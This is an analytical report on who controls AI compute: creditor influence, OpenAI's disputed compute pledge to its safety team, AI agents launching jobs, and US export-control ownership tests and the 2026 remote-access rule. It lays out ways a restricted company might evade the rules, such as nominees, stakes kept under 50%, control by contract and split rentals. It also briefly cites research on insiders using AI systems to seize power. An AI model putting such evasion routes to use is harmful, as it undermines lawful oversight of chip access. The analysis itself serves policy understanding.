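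Courts have been reluctant to treat tough creditors as shadow directors. In *Re PFTZM* (1995), the landlords of a hotel company that had fallen behind with its rent attended weekly meetings with its managers. The judge decided that they were protecting their interests as creditors rather than acting as directors. By the same reasoning, C could probably require weekly usage reports from L, or refuse to supply more chips without a deposit, without becoming a shadow director. Instructing L's directors on which models to train would be harder to defend as debt collection. UK law treats parent companies more leniently for some of these duties, and the test might not help if L were registered outside the UK.

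### Who allocates chips inside the lab

When no outsider directs L, the most important decisions about its compute are internal. L's researchers may want the 9,000 chips for a new model, while its product managers want them to serve users, and L pays C the same amount either way. The person who chooses between these uses may have more influence on what the cluster computes than any shareholder.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It publicly promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years.

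Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept this promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI broke up the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

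The wording of the pledge makes it hard to test. The phrase "secured to date" seems to fix the total as of July 2023. Suppose a lab had 100,000 chips when it made such a pledge and a million three years later. Twenty per cent of the original chips would be 20,000, only 2% of the later total. The four-year period also leaves the timing open, so the lab could provide very little at first and say it would catch up later.

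A shortfall after ten months therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But the reports came from people close to the team, Leike's public account supports them, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before the four years were over. OpenAI could have shown whether it kept the promise by publishing how much compute it had counted and how much the team had used. The promise didn't include any outside check.

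The episode also shows the limits of a supplier's influence. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and largest investor, but OpenAI maintained that it alone decided how to divide resources between safety and other work. Internal allocation may be even harder to track at Anthropic, because it treats its compute as one shared pool and can move chips between research and serving customers without changing the contracts.

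Recent work on AI governance recommends that companies disclose more about such decisions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a few people in charge of a leading developer could use its systems to seize power, and recommends that developers share information about how they use their compute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI companies use their own advanced models internally. It proposes internal policies that set out who may use these models and for what, with some disclosure to selected outsiders.

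The proposed figures for each team's share of compute could have settled the argument over OpenAI's 20%, but they would not show who decided the shares. To show that, L might have to state who can approve a job that uses, say, 1,000 chips for a week, and who can overrule that person. Publishing the details could reveal L's research plans to competitors, which is a good reason to give some details only to a regulator or an auditor.

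It is harder to identify the person in charge when staff let AI agents launch jobs. An engineer at L might give an agent a budget of 500 chips and ask it to find a better training method. The agent would choose and start the experiments, perhaps hundreds overnight, while the engineer would only set the goal and budget and be able to stop it. The law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, and a program can't be an agent in the sense used above, so L would normally remain responsible. C would see jobs from a valid account and probably couldn't tell whether a person had chosen them. L would need to record who gave the AI agent its task and limits, and whether the agent could pass part of its budget to other agents. Otherwise L's records might show only the name of an automated account.

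## Tracing who stands behind a customer

L has a board, published models and a reputation, so C can find out a lot about it before signing a contract. K is harder to check, because R may know it only as an account with a Singapore address and a working payment method, and C may not know that K exists. Both suppliers need to know whether K is buying for itself or for P, the Chinese company on the Entity List that owns part of K.

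Officials can trace a customer's owners in several ways, which can give different answers for the same company. The legal owner of a share is whoever the company's records name as its holder. K's legal owners are P, H and the other shareholders, any of whom could be holding shares for somebody else. A 50% ownership test adds up the stakes that restricted parties hold, directly or through other companies. A headquarters test depends on where the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whether or not its records name them.

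Suppose K wants to buy its own American servers. It may need a licence because of where the servers are going or because of who owns K.

### The 50 percent rule

This way of calculating ownership comes from financial sanctions. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "blocked" people and companies, whose property Americans must freeze. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends the block to any entity in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if the entity is not on the list. OFAC had not previously added together the stakes of separate owners.

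Under OFAC's definition, reproduced in Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, indirect ownership runs only through companies that blocked persons own at least half of. If a blocked person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, OFAC treats B as blocked. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that when blocked persons own less than half of a company, OFAC ignores that company's stakes in other companies instead of counting them in proportion to the blocked persons' share.

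The Entity List's restrictions used to cover a listed company's branches in the same country, but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal person, unless BIS listed it too. A listed company could therefore set up a new company and buy through it until BIS listed that one as well. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced this standard with OFAC's. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more listed parties. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that BIS also adopted OFAC's way of calculating indirect stakes.

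Applying the rule to K starts with P, at the top of the ownership chain. P is on the Entity List, so its 25% stake in K counts. P also owns 50% of H, the minimum for the rule to cover H, so H's 30% stake in K counts in full. Together the stakes total 55%, so the rule covers K.

Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives a smaller number. P owns half of H, so its economic interest in K is its direct 25% plus half of H's 30%, or 40%. If both companies paid out all their profits, P would receive 40 cents of every dollar of K's profit.

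The table changes one number at a time. In each case the other shareholders make up the difference.

| Change to the ownership | Stake attributed to P | Does the rule cover K? | P's economic interest in K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Yes | 40% |
| P owns 49% of H | 25% | No | 39.7% |
| P owns all of H | 55% | Yes | 55% |
| P owns 20% of K directly | 50% | Yes | 35% |
| P owns 19% of K directly | 49% | No | 34% |
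| H owns 25% of K | 50% | Yes | 37.5% |
| H owns 24% of K | 49% | No | 37% |

If P sells one in every 50 of its shares in H, its economic interest in K barely changes, but its attributed stake in K falls from 55% to 25% and the rule no longer covers K. Selling a fifth of its direct stake in K would reduce P's economic interest far more, yet the rule would still cover K.

P could exploit this on a larger scale. If it owned 49% of K and 49% of H, and H owned the other 51% of K, P would have an economic interest of about 74% in K. The rule would attribute only 49% to P, because P's stake in H would be just below the threshold and H's stake in K would not count. The rule can also cover companies in which a listed company has little economic interest. If a listed company owns exactly half of one company, which owns half of a second, and so on down to a fourth, its economic interest in the fourth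 is only 6.25%, yet the rule covers all four.

This has some logic, because BIS is worried about who might get the chips, and dividends are a poor guide to that. If P controls H, it can use all of H's votes at K's meetings, including those paid for by the investors who own the other half of H. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled their railroads in much the same way. But owning exactly half of a company doesn't guarantee control, since whoever owns the other half can block any ordinary resolution. The rule still treats half as enough, so exporters don't have to investigate who wins the votes.

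When several listed parties own parts of the same company, the strictest restrictions on any of them apply to the company, however small that party's stake. In one of Baker McKenzie's examples, a party on the Entity List owns 2% of a company and a party on BIS's separate list of military end users owns 48%, and the Entity List restrictions apply to the whole company.

Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) said that many thousands of additional foreign companies could no longer receive American goods under the rule, while BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications a year. Both could be right, because many of these companies may never buy controlled goods, and an exporter that expects a refusal may drop the customer instead of applying.

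### A suspension tied to trade talks

The Affiliates Rule is not in force. It took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks, until BIS (2025) suspended it for a year. The suspension was part of a trade deal in which China suspended export restrictions on rare-earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that the new date matches the extended US–China trade truce.

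Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the extension doesn't repeal or change the rule. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return when the suspension ends. National Law Review says it takes effect on 10 January, but a suspension that runs through 10 January should keep it out of force until the 11th.

In the meantime, BIS has returned to its old standard, under which P's 55% stake does not by itself extend the Entity List's restrictions to K, because K is a separate legal person that BIS has not listed. That could change in January even if K's ownership stays the same, and the outcome may depend on negotiations over minerals.

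Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do until then. The Affiliates Rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to BIS's "know your customer" guidance. Under it, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign customer must find out how much. If it can't, it must get a licence unless an exception applies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that this duty continues during the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's own summary, which lists the part of the regulations containing Red Flag 29 among those the extension affects. Older duties still apply. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* cites a general prohibition on dealing with any company that an exporter has reason to know is a front for a listed party in an unauthorised deal.

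### Who is K's ultimate parent?

BIS confirmed in guidance of May 2026 that advanced chips going anywhere outside the United States need a licence if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. This headquarters test applies whether or not the company is on the Entity List. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the licence requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and stayed in force after BIS decided not to enforce that rule. BIS used the same test in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

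If P is K's ultimate parent, K therefore needs a licence for advanced chips even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. But the licence requirement gives no percentage for identifying a company's ultimate parent. BIS used the phrase in its published answers to exporters on an earlier licence exception, and again in BIS (2024) when it revised the exceptions, both times as though the parent were already known. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), BIS answered only one question about the May guidance, and that question was about which goods the guidance covers.

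When one company owns most of another, it is usually clear that it is the parent. Nobody owns most of K or H, so identifying the parent depends on who can outvote whom. Suppose thousands of small investors own the other half of H and rarely vote. P then controls H in practice, which gives it 55% of the votes in K. It is natural to call P the parent of K, and also the ultimate parent unless another company controls P.

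Now suppose a single Singapore family owns the other half of H. P can't make H do anything without the family's agreement. P can therefore be sure of only 25% of K's votes, and if no one else controls K, K is arguably its own ultimate parent, headquartered in Singapore. The Affiliates Rule would give the same answer in both cases, because P still owns 50% of H.

A cautious supplier would probably treat K as Chinese-controlled in the first case, and apply for a licence or ask BIS in the second. A less cautious one could argue that "parent" means a majority owner and that K has none. Commentators also describe the November rule's test differently. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to the headquarters of the ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers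 to entities "owned or controlled" by parties in the listed countries. Jones Day's broader wording would make it easier to treat K as a Chinese customer without deciding which company is its ultimate parent.

Manus, an AI-agent company that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Such a move can change the result of a headquarters test even if the owners and engineers stay the same, unless officials check where managers make decisions instead of relying on the registered address.

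### Below the threshold

A company on a restricted-party list that owns 49% of a customer can often largely control it, especially if the other shareholders are small and disorganised. The Affiliates Rule doesn't cover the customer, because the rule's 50% threshold is based on ownership, not control. BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared board members as a red flag that calls for further checks. It can also list the customer by name, and in 2025 it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

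Under Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows P owns part of a customer but can't find out how much may need a licence, even if the true figure is 5%. An exporter that knows P owns 49% can ship without one, provided its checks find no sign that the goods are meant for P and no other rule requires a licence. This gives exporters a reason to prefer customers who disclose their ownership, but it also gives listed companies a reason to keep their stakes just under 50%.

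The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. BIS gives the example of two listed companies that own 35% and 15% of another company, for a total of 50%. The rule covers that company even if its two listed owners have never voted the same way. But it doesn't count the stakes of five Chinese companies that each own 20% of a customer if none of the five is listed or covered. The headquarters test may miss this customer too, because it depends on finding one parent. If the five owners had agreed to vote together, they could reasonably be said to control the customer jointly, but a supplier would have to know about the agreement.

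A sale can turn a covered subsidiary into an independent company. Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019, sold its Honor phone business to a group of dealers and other buyers in November 2020 and said it would keep no shares. Honor could then buy from American chip companies again. A sale may end the seller's influence or change little beyond the registered owner. If P sells its 25% of K to a former executive, it might lend him the money for the purchase and keep the right to buy the shares back. The attributed stake would then fall to H's 30%, well below the threshold, even though P could recover its shares at any time.

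Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting chips to China, began as part of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, which split it off in 2023. That history gives a supplier good reason to ask who bought the shares and where the money came from, though it doesn't prove who controls Megaspeed now.

Nominees are harder to find because the ownership record itself is misleading. A nominee holds shares in their own name for another person, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as convenience or privacy. Suppose P has cut its stake in H to 49%, so that only its direct 25% of K counts. If one of K's "other shareholders" is secretly holding another 25% for P, the true total is 50% and the rule covers K, but a supplier that reads K's share register would see only 25% in P's name.

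BIS enforces the rule on a strict-liability basis, so an exporter can break it without knowing who owns the customer, though its knowledge affects the penalty. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that exporters can't comply without tracing foreign customers up to their ultimate beneficial owners. This is probably right, but a supplier will often get this information from the customer, and a customer that is hiding P has a strong reason to lie.

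### Control by contract

One company can control another without owning any of its shares. Many Chinese internet companies have long relied on this to raise money abroad, because China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. Chinese founders own the operating company, which holds the licences. Foreign investors buy shares in a separate company, often in the Cayman Islands, that owns a subsidiary in China.

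The subsidiary then signs contracts with the operating company and its founders. It provides services for a fee that takes most of the operating company's profits. The founders give it their votes by power of attorney, pledge their shares to it and grant it an option to buy them. People in the industry call this a VIE structure, after the accounting rules on variable interest entities, which let the Cayman company consolidate a business it doesn't own.

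If BIS put the Cayman company on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would cover its Chinese subsidiary but not the operating company, because the Cayman company owns none of the operating company's equity. For advanced chips, this gap matters little when the operating company is headquartered in China, because the headquarters test applies to it directly. The gap matters more if somebody uses the same contracts outside China.

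P could sell all its shares in K and H to two Singapore residents and have them sign contracts like these. The residents would be the legal owners, and the stake attributed to P would be zero. P would still choose K's directors, take its profits and have the right to buy it for a nominal price. P would be K's ultimate parent if control by contract alone is enough to make a company a "parent". Accounting rules suggest that it is, but BIS's licence requirement does not specify.

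However, contracts give weaker control than shares. In 2011 Yahoo, then a large shareholder in the Chinese internet company Alibaba, disclosed that the payment business Alipay had moved to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Investors in the offshore company had little power to reverse the transfer. P would run a similar risk with its two residents, particularly because a court might refuse to enforce contracts designed to evade export controls. P might still accept that risk for a few months of computing, since it would already have K's trained models by the time the residents turned against it.

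### Registers of beneficial owners

A public register could save suppliers much of this work. Since 2016, British companies have had to identify their "people with significant control" in a register that anyone can search for free. These are individuals who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise have the right to exercise significant influence or control over the company, or actually do so. The last category can include control by contract, so in principle the British test could identify the person behind P's arrangement with the two residents.

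The register is less helpful with K's original shareholdings. If K were a British company, P's direct stake of exactly 25% would fall just short of the "more than 25%" threshold. British law counts shares held through another company only if the holder has a majority stake in that company, which can mean most of the votes or dominant influence. P's half of H is not a majority, so the person who controls P might stay off the register, although the Affiliates Rule would attribute 55% of K to P. If P held one more share in either K or H, that person could have to be registered.

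For years the British register's main weakness was that Companies House, which runs it, published what companies filed without checking it. In November 2025 Companies House began requiring people with significant control to verify their identity, with those already registered to follow over the next year. Verification makes it harder to invent an owner, but it doesn't reveal when a real person is holding the shares for P.

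The United States planned a larger register and then gave up most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act required about 32 million companies to report anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Only government agencies and some banks could have used the data. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but they no longer have to name American owners. Because the exemption came from the Treasury rather than Congress, a later administration could reverse it by regulation.

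This gap adds to the one in the Affiliates Rule, which applies only to foreign companies. Suppose P sets up a company in Delaware and uses it to open an account with R. The rule would not cover the Delaware company even if P owned all of it, and the company would not have to report its owners to the Treasury. It would still need any licence required to export chips, and the headquarters test could still lead to P as its parent. But R would have to identify P without a federal register of owners.

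K appears in neither the British nor the American register, because it is a Singapore company with no registered business in either country. Singapore requires companies to keep a register of their controllers and file the information with the government, but only public agencies can consult it. R would have to ask K for a copy of its register and decide whether to believe it.

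## When a remote renter counts as the end user

If P is K's ultimate parent, a supplier would need an American licence to ship H100s to K's office in Singapore, because P has its headquarters in China. But K has never taken delivery of a chip; it rents 1,000 of them from R and uses them over a network. For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export, so K's rental would probably have needed no licence. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has required a licence for a rental of this size, and it now argues that some larger rentals have needed one since 2023.

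### Computing capacity as a service

American export rules control goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the rules, because the provider sends the user none of these. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreign customers who used software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

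This approach treats the machine as the sensitive item, so it works less well for AI training, where the customer mainly wants the weights. K gets the same weights whether the chips are in its own office or in another country.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the headquarters test for advanced chips in section 744.23(a)(3) of the Export Administration Regulations. The section requires a licence to send the chips abroad "for an entity" that meets the test (a "covered company" below). The requirement took effect on 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

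The word "for" might cover only a company that receives the chips, or also one that uses them remotely. The 2023 rule did not settle this, but BIS's later statements suggested the narrower reading. In May 2025, BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if a supplier knew that a cloud provider would use the supplier's chips to train a model for a covered company, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS would have had little reason to limit the warning in this way if every large rental to a Chinese company already needed a licence.

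Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips in this period. Chinese companies could apparently rent there what they could not lawfully buy, which also gave them less reason to smuggle chips, according to National Law Review (2026). By January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had begun to pay more attention to renters. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required some licence applicants to list remote end users by where their ultimate parent companies were headquartered. But exporters still could not be sure which older rules applied. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion.

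### The 12-million limit

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November as Federal Register document 2026-23529. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Unusually, the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

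Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they are destined for a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule also applies to servers that contain the chips and to related software and technology. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking an obvious question.

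To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of those operations in bits. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 TPP. Together, 757 H100s have 11,984,824 TPP, just under the limit, and one more chip takes the total over it, to 12,000,656. The table uses National Law Review's figures for other hardware.

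| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

K's 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, about a third more than the limit. The limit is low by recent standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. By comparison, 758 H100s need only about one megawatt, based on their rated power of 700 watts each and Epoch AI's rule of doubling that for the whole site.

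The limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. As worded, a covered company could rent 757 H100s for two years, or about 13 million chip-hours, but could not rent 758 for an afternoon. If the 757 chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, they would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in those two years. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, though far less than the largest developers use now.

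BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings. Linked data centers share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest.

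A customer may have more success dividing its own purchases. K could rent 757 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers, or 15,140 in all, without exceeding the limit at any of them. Training one large model across so many sites would be hard, but K could run 20 smaller jobs or answer users' questions. If K connected the sites with its own software, they might count as linked, though the providers might not know.

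It is also unclear whether operators must add together the access of unrelated covered companies, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes. Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would use 4.7 million TPP apiece, well under the limit, but 14.2 million together. A cautious operator would have to count their use together.

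### Compute used on someone else's behalf

The limit covers access provided "to or for" covered companies, whether directly or through an intermediary. The rental therefore still needs a licence when R is between C and K, but R's involvement makes it harder for C to know this.

The word "for" could extend the rule much further. BIS's introduction to the rule includes customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a covered company, take part in the training, or provide models to such a company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that suppliers will have to look more closely at their customers. If L supplied a model to a Chinese bank, C would have to ask whether L's chips counted, even if L had no Chinese owners.

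L's 9,000 chips have a total of 142 million TPP. BIS could count only the chips that L uses for the bank, which might be very few, or it could treat the whole cluster as serving a customer that provides models to a covered company. The broader reading would require a licence for most of a data centre because of an ordinary commercial sale. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but it would be hard to apply to a training run, since L uses the resulting model for all its customers.

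### When the chips stay put but the customer changes

Section 744.24 can apply long after a shipment. Under the export regulations, a change in how someone uses an item can count as a transfer within a foreign country, even if nobody moves the item. Suppose Nvidia's distributor lawfully shipped the chips to V's data centre when the data centre had no covered customers. If R signed up K two years later, this could require a new licence, even though the chips were still in the same racks with the same operator.

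BIS places this duty on the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer. V owns the chips, C operates them and R made the contract with K, so any of the three might need the licence. Their knowledge of the customer narrows the choice. R knows that K is its customer, C may not, and V probably doesn't know who C's customers are. C has the strongest practical reason to apply, because it possesses the chips and cannot easily replace them if BIS restricts its supply.

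C will also have to prepare for questions from its suppliers. To show that it lacks knowledge of a restricted use, a supplier must find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks should cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on headquarters. C might therefore have to tell Nvidia about a customer with a large Chinese shareholder even if the customer didn't need a licence.

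If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a restricted use. Suppose C wants to buy replacement servers, but R refuses to name its customers because C might poach them. C can't show who uses R's 7,000 chips, so its supplier may have to stop the sale, even if all of R's customers are harmless. To avoid a repeat, C will probably insist on access to R's customer records when it next renews the contract.

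A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use would need one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that data centres go further and write audit rights, resale limits and a right to suspend customers into their contracts. It advises lenders to make export-control breaches count as a default. A lender to V that took this advice could gain the right to seize the chips because of a customer V had never heard of.

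### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to covered companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application isn't enough. BIS promises only to review applications case by case, so a data centre that applies in November could still have to disconnect a customer in February if BIS hasn't answered.

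This part of the rule doesn't define a "significant volume", although BIS seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". C could therefore lose access to the next generation of Nvidia chips by keeping a customer with a sixteenth of its present cluster.

The rule exempts compute that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online shop could use thousands of chips to decide which shoes to show each visitor. If it also used those chips to train a chatbot that wrote product descriptions, it would lose the exemption, which excludes any system that generates new content. The supplier must report details such as the customer, the computing power and the checks it has made.

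Even this exemption is uncertain. Katten points out that the introduction to BIS's rule gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, while the text of the rule exempts them without a time limit. The text of a regulation normally takes priority over its introduction, but a data centre serving a large Chinese retailer would be wise to ask BIS before February which applies.

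### Licences for five countries

The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips, and servers containing them, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptably high. The requirement depends on where the hardware goes, so it applies even if no Chinese company will use the hardware. K's Singapore address doesn't trigger it, because nobody is shipping K any hardware. If V's data centre were in Malaysia, shipping new servers there for C would require a licence.

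Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must state the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and export classification, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month.

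These reports could help BIS trace who receives the hardware, but they are tied to shipments, and K's rental might begin a year after the last server arrived. A report on C's servers could therefore be complete and correct when the supplier filed it and still omit K. The 12-million limit also still applies to American companies despite the exemption. If C were American, it could receive servers in Malaysia without a licence but then need one to serve K.

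BIS can add more countries, and has threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight also describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which exempts transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

### More than half of the compute

BIS reinterpreted the old rule in the introduction to the new one. It considers chips to be "for" a covered company under section 744.23 if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote end user of the data centre's computing capacity. BIS defines "primary" as more than 50% of total compute.

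This test can give a different answer from the 12-million limit, as the table shows for data centres that contain only H100s.

| Chips a covered company rents | Aggregate TPP | Share of site | Over 12 million? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 16,000 (K) | 15.8 million | 6.25% | Yes | No |
| 757 of 16,000 | 12.0 million, just under the limit | 4.7% | No | No |
| 8,000 of 16,000 | 126.7 million | 50% | Yes | No |
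| 9,000 of 16,000 | 142.5 million | 56.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 700 of 1,000 | 11.1 million | 70% | No | Yes |

A customer's share of a data centre is a reasonable way to find out whom the site mainly serves, but a poor measure of how much the customer can do with its chips. At a site the size of Colossus 1, a company could rent 49% and have the equivalent of more than 137,000 H100s without becoming the primary user. The 12-million limit addresses this weakness, but it also makes K's use of a small part of the cluster a reason to license chips for the whole site.

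The phrase "total compute" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to capacity or actual use. Suppose a covered company rents 400 of a site's 1,000 chips and uses them 90% of the time, while other customers use the remaining 600 chips 40% of the time. The company has 40% of the capacity but does 60% of the computing. Capacity seems the better measure, because an exporter can find it in a contract before shipping the chips, whereas actual use may change from day to day.

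### INF Tech, Tencent and Megaspeed

Press investigations in late 2025 described several rentals of the kind BIS now wants to control. The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Aivres, a California server company partly owned by China's Inspur, had sold the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison 32 racks for about $100 million, and Indosat rented them to INF Tech. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with American export controls.

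By National Law Review's figures, 32 GB200 racks have 82.9 million TPP, nearly seven times the new limit. To repeat the deal today, Indosat would need one licence for INF Tech's use and another because the racks would go to Indonesia. It is harder to say whether the original sale broke the 2023 rule as BIS now reads it. INF Tech would have been the primary user if the racks made up most of the data centre's compute, but perhaps not if Indosat had a larger cluster in the same building.

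The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese technology company Tencent had access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese marketing services company that had moved into data centres. Even 10,000 B200s would have 360 million TPP, 30 times the limit. Japan isn't one of the five countries with a new destination licence, so a deal like this would depend entirely on section 744.24. Tencent also dealt through an intermediary, which makes Datasection's checks on the intermediary's customers especially important.

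The accusations against the Singapore company Megaspeed concern diversion as well as rental. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

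Nvidia's answer would not settle the matter under the new rule. Physical inspections and devices that report each chip's location can show that nobody has moved the hardware to China, but they can't show who is using it from there.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's strongest legal argument is that it is still controlling chip exports, and that the rental is only its reason for doing so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports of sensitive goods, and end-use controls are an established part of that system. If BIS may refuse to license a chip for a missile factory, it can plausibly refuse to license one for a data centre that will serve a Chinese AI company.

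Critics reply that BIS is using chips as an excuse to regulate a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that its sponsors in Congress described as expanding the agency's powers over cloud computing. That support suggests BIS lacked those powers but doesn't prove it, since an agency may support a law that would remove doubt about authority it already has.

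BIS's case is strongest for a new shipment to a data centre that has already promised capacity to a covered company, because there is an ordinary export for BIS to license. It is weaker when C already has the chips and takes on a new customer, though BIS can call that a change of use. The 90-day deadline is the hardest part to defend, because K might have been using the same chips in the same way for two years, in which case there is no new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale finds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a licence for such an arrangement would lift. BIS's threat of future export restrictions may be a way around this problem, since its power over C's next shipment is much clearer than its power over K's existing rental.

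### A new reading of an old rule

BIS claims that the control in section 744.23 "is not, and has never been limited only to" companies that receive chips. It has advised anyone who broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. Almost nobody was warning suppliers about this reading in 2024, but a supplier may have broken the law that year if it knowingly shipped chips to a Malaysian site where a Chinese company would use 60% of the compute.

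BIS's interpretation has some merit. In ordinary English, a cluster built to order for a Chinese company is "for" that company even if someone else keeps it in another country. The 2023 rule would also have been easy to evade if a covered company could have a foreign firm buy chips and then rent all of them remotely.

But most of the evidence from the time weighs against BIS's claim that the prohibition already existed. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had put computing services outside the export rules. When it issued the 2023 rule, it asked the public how it should deal with Chinese access to cloud computing, which it would have had little reason to ask if the rule already covered the largest cases. Nothing in the wording of section 744.23(a)(3) suggests a 50% threshold either. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the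 idea that the prohibition had been there all along.

An exporter can accept that BIS may adopt the 50% test from now on and still object to penalties for past exports. Deciding whether to disclose those exports is hard, because disclosure normally reduces a penalty but also gives BIS the facts of a case the exporter might have won. A supplier whose Chinese customer used 20% of a site has much less to worry about, because that customer isn't the primary user even under BIS's new reading.

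### Data centres inside the United States

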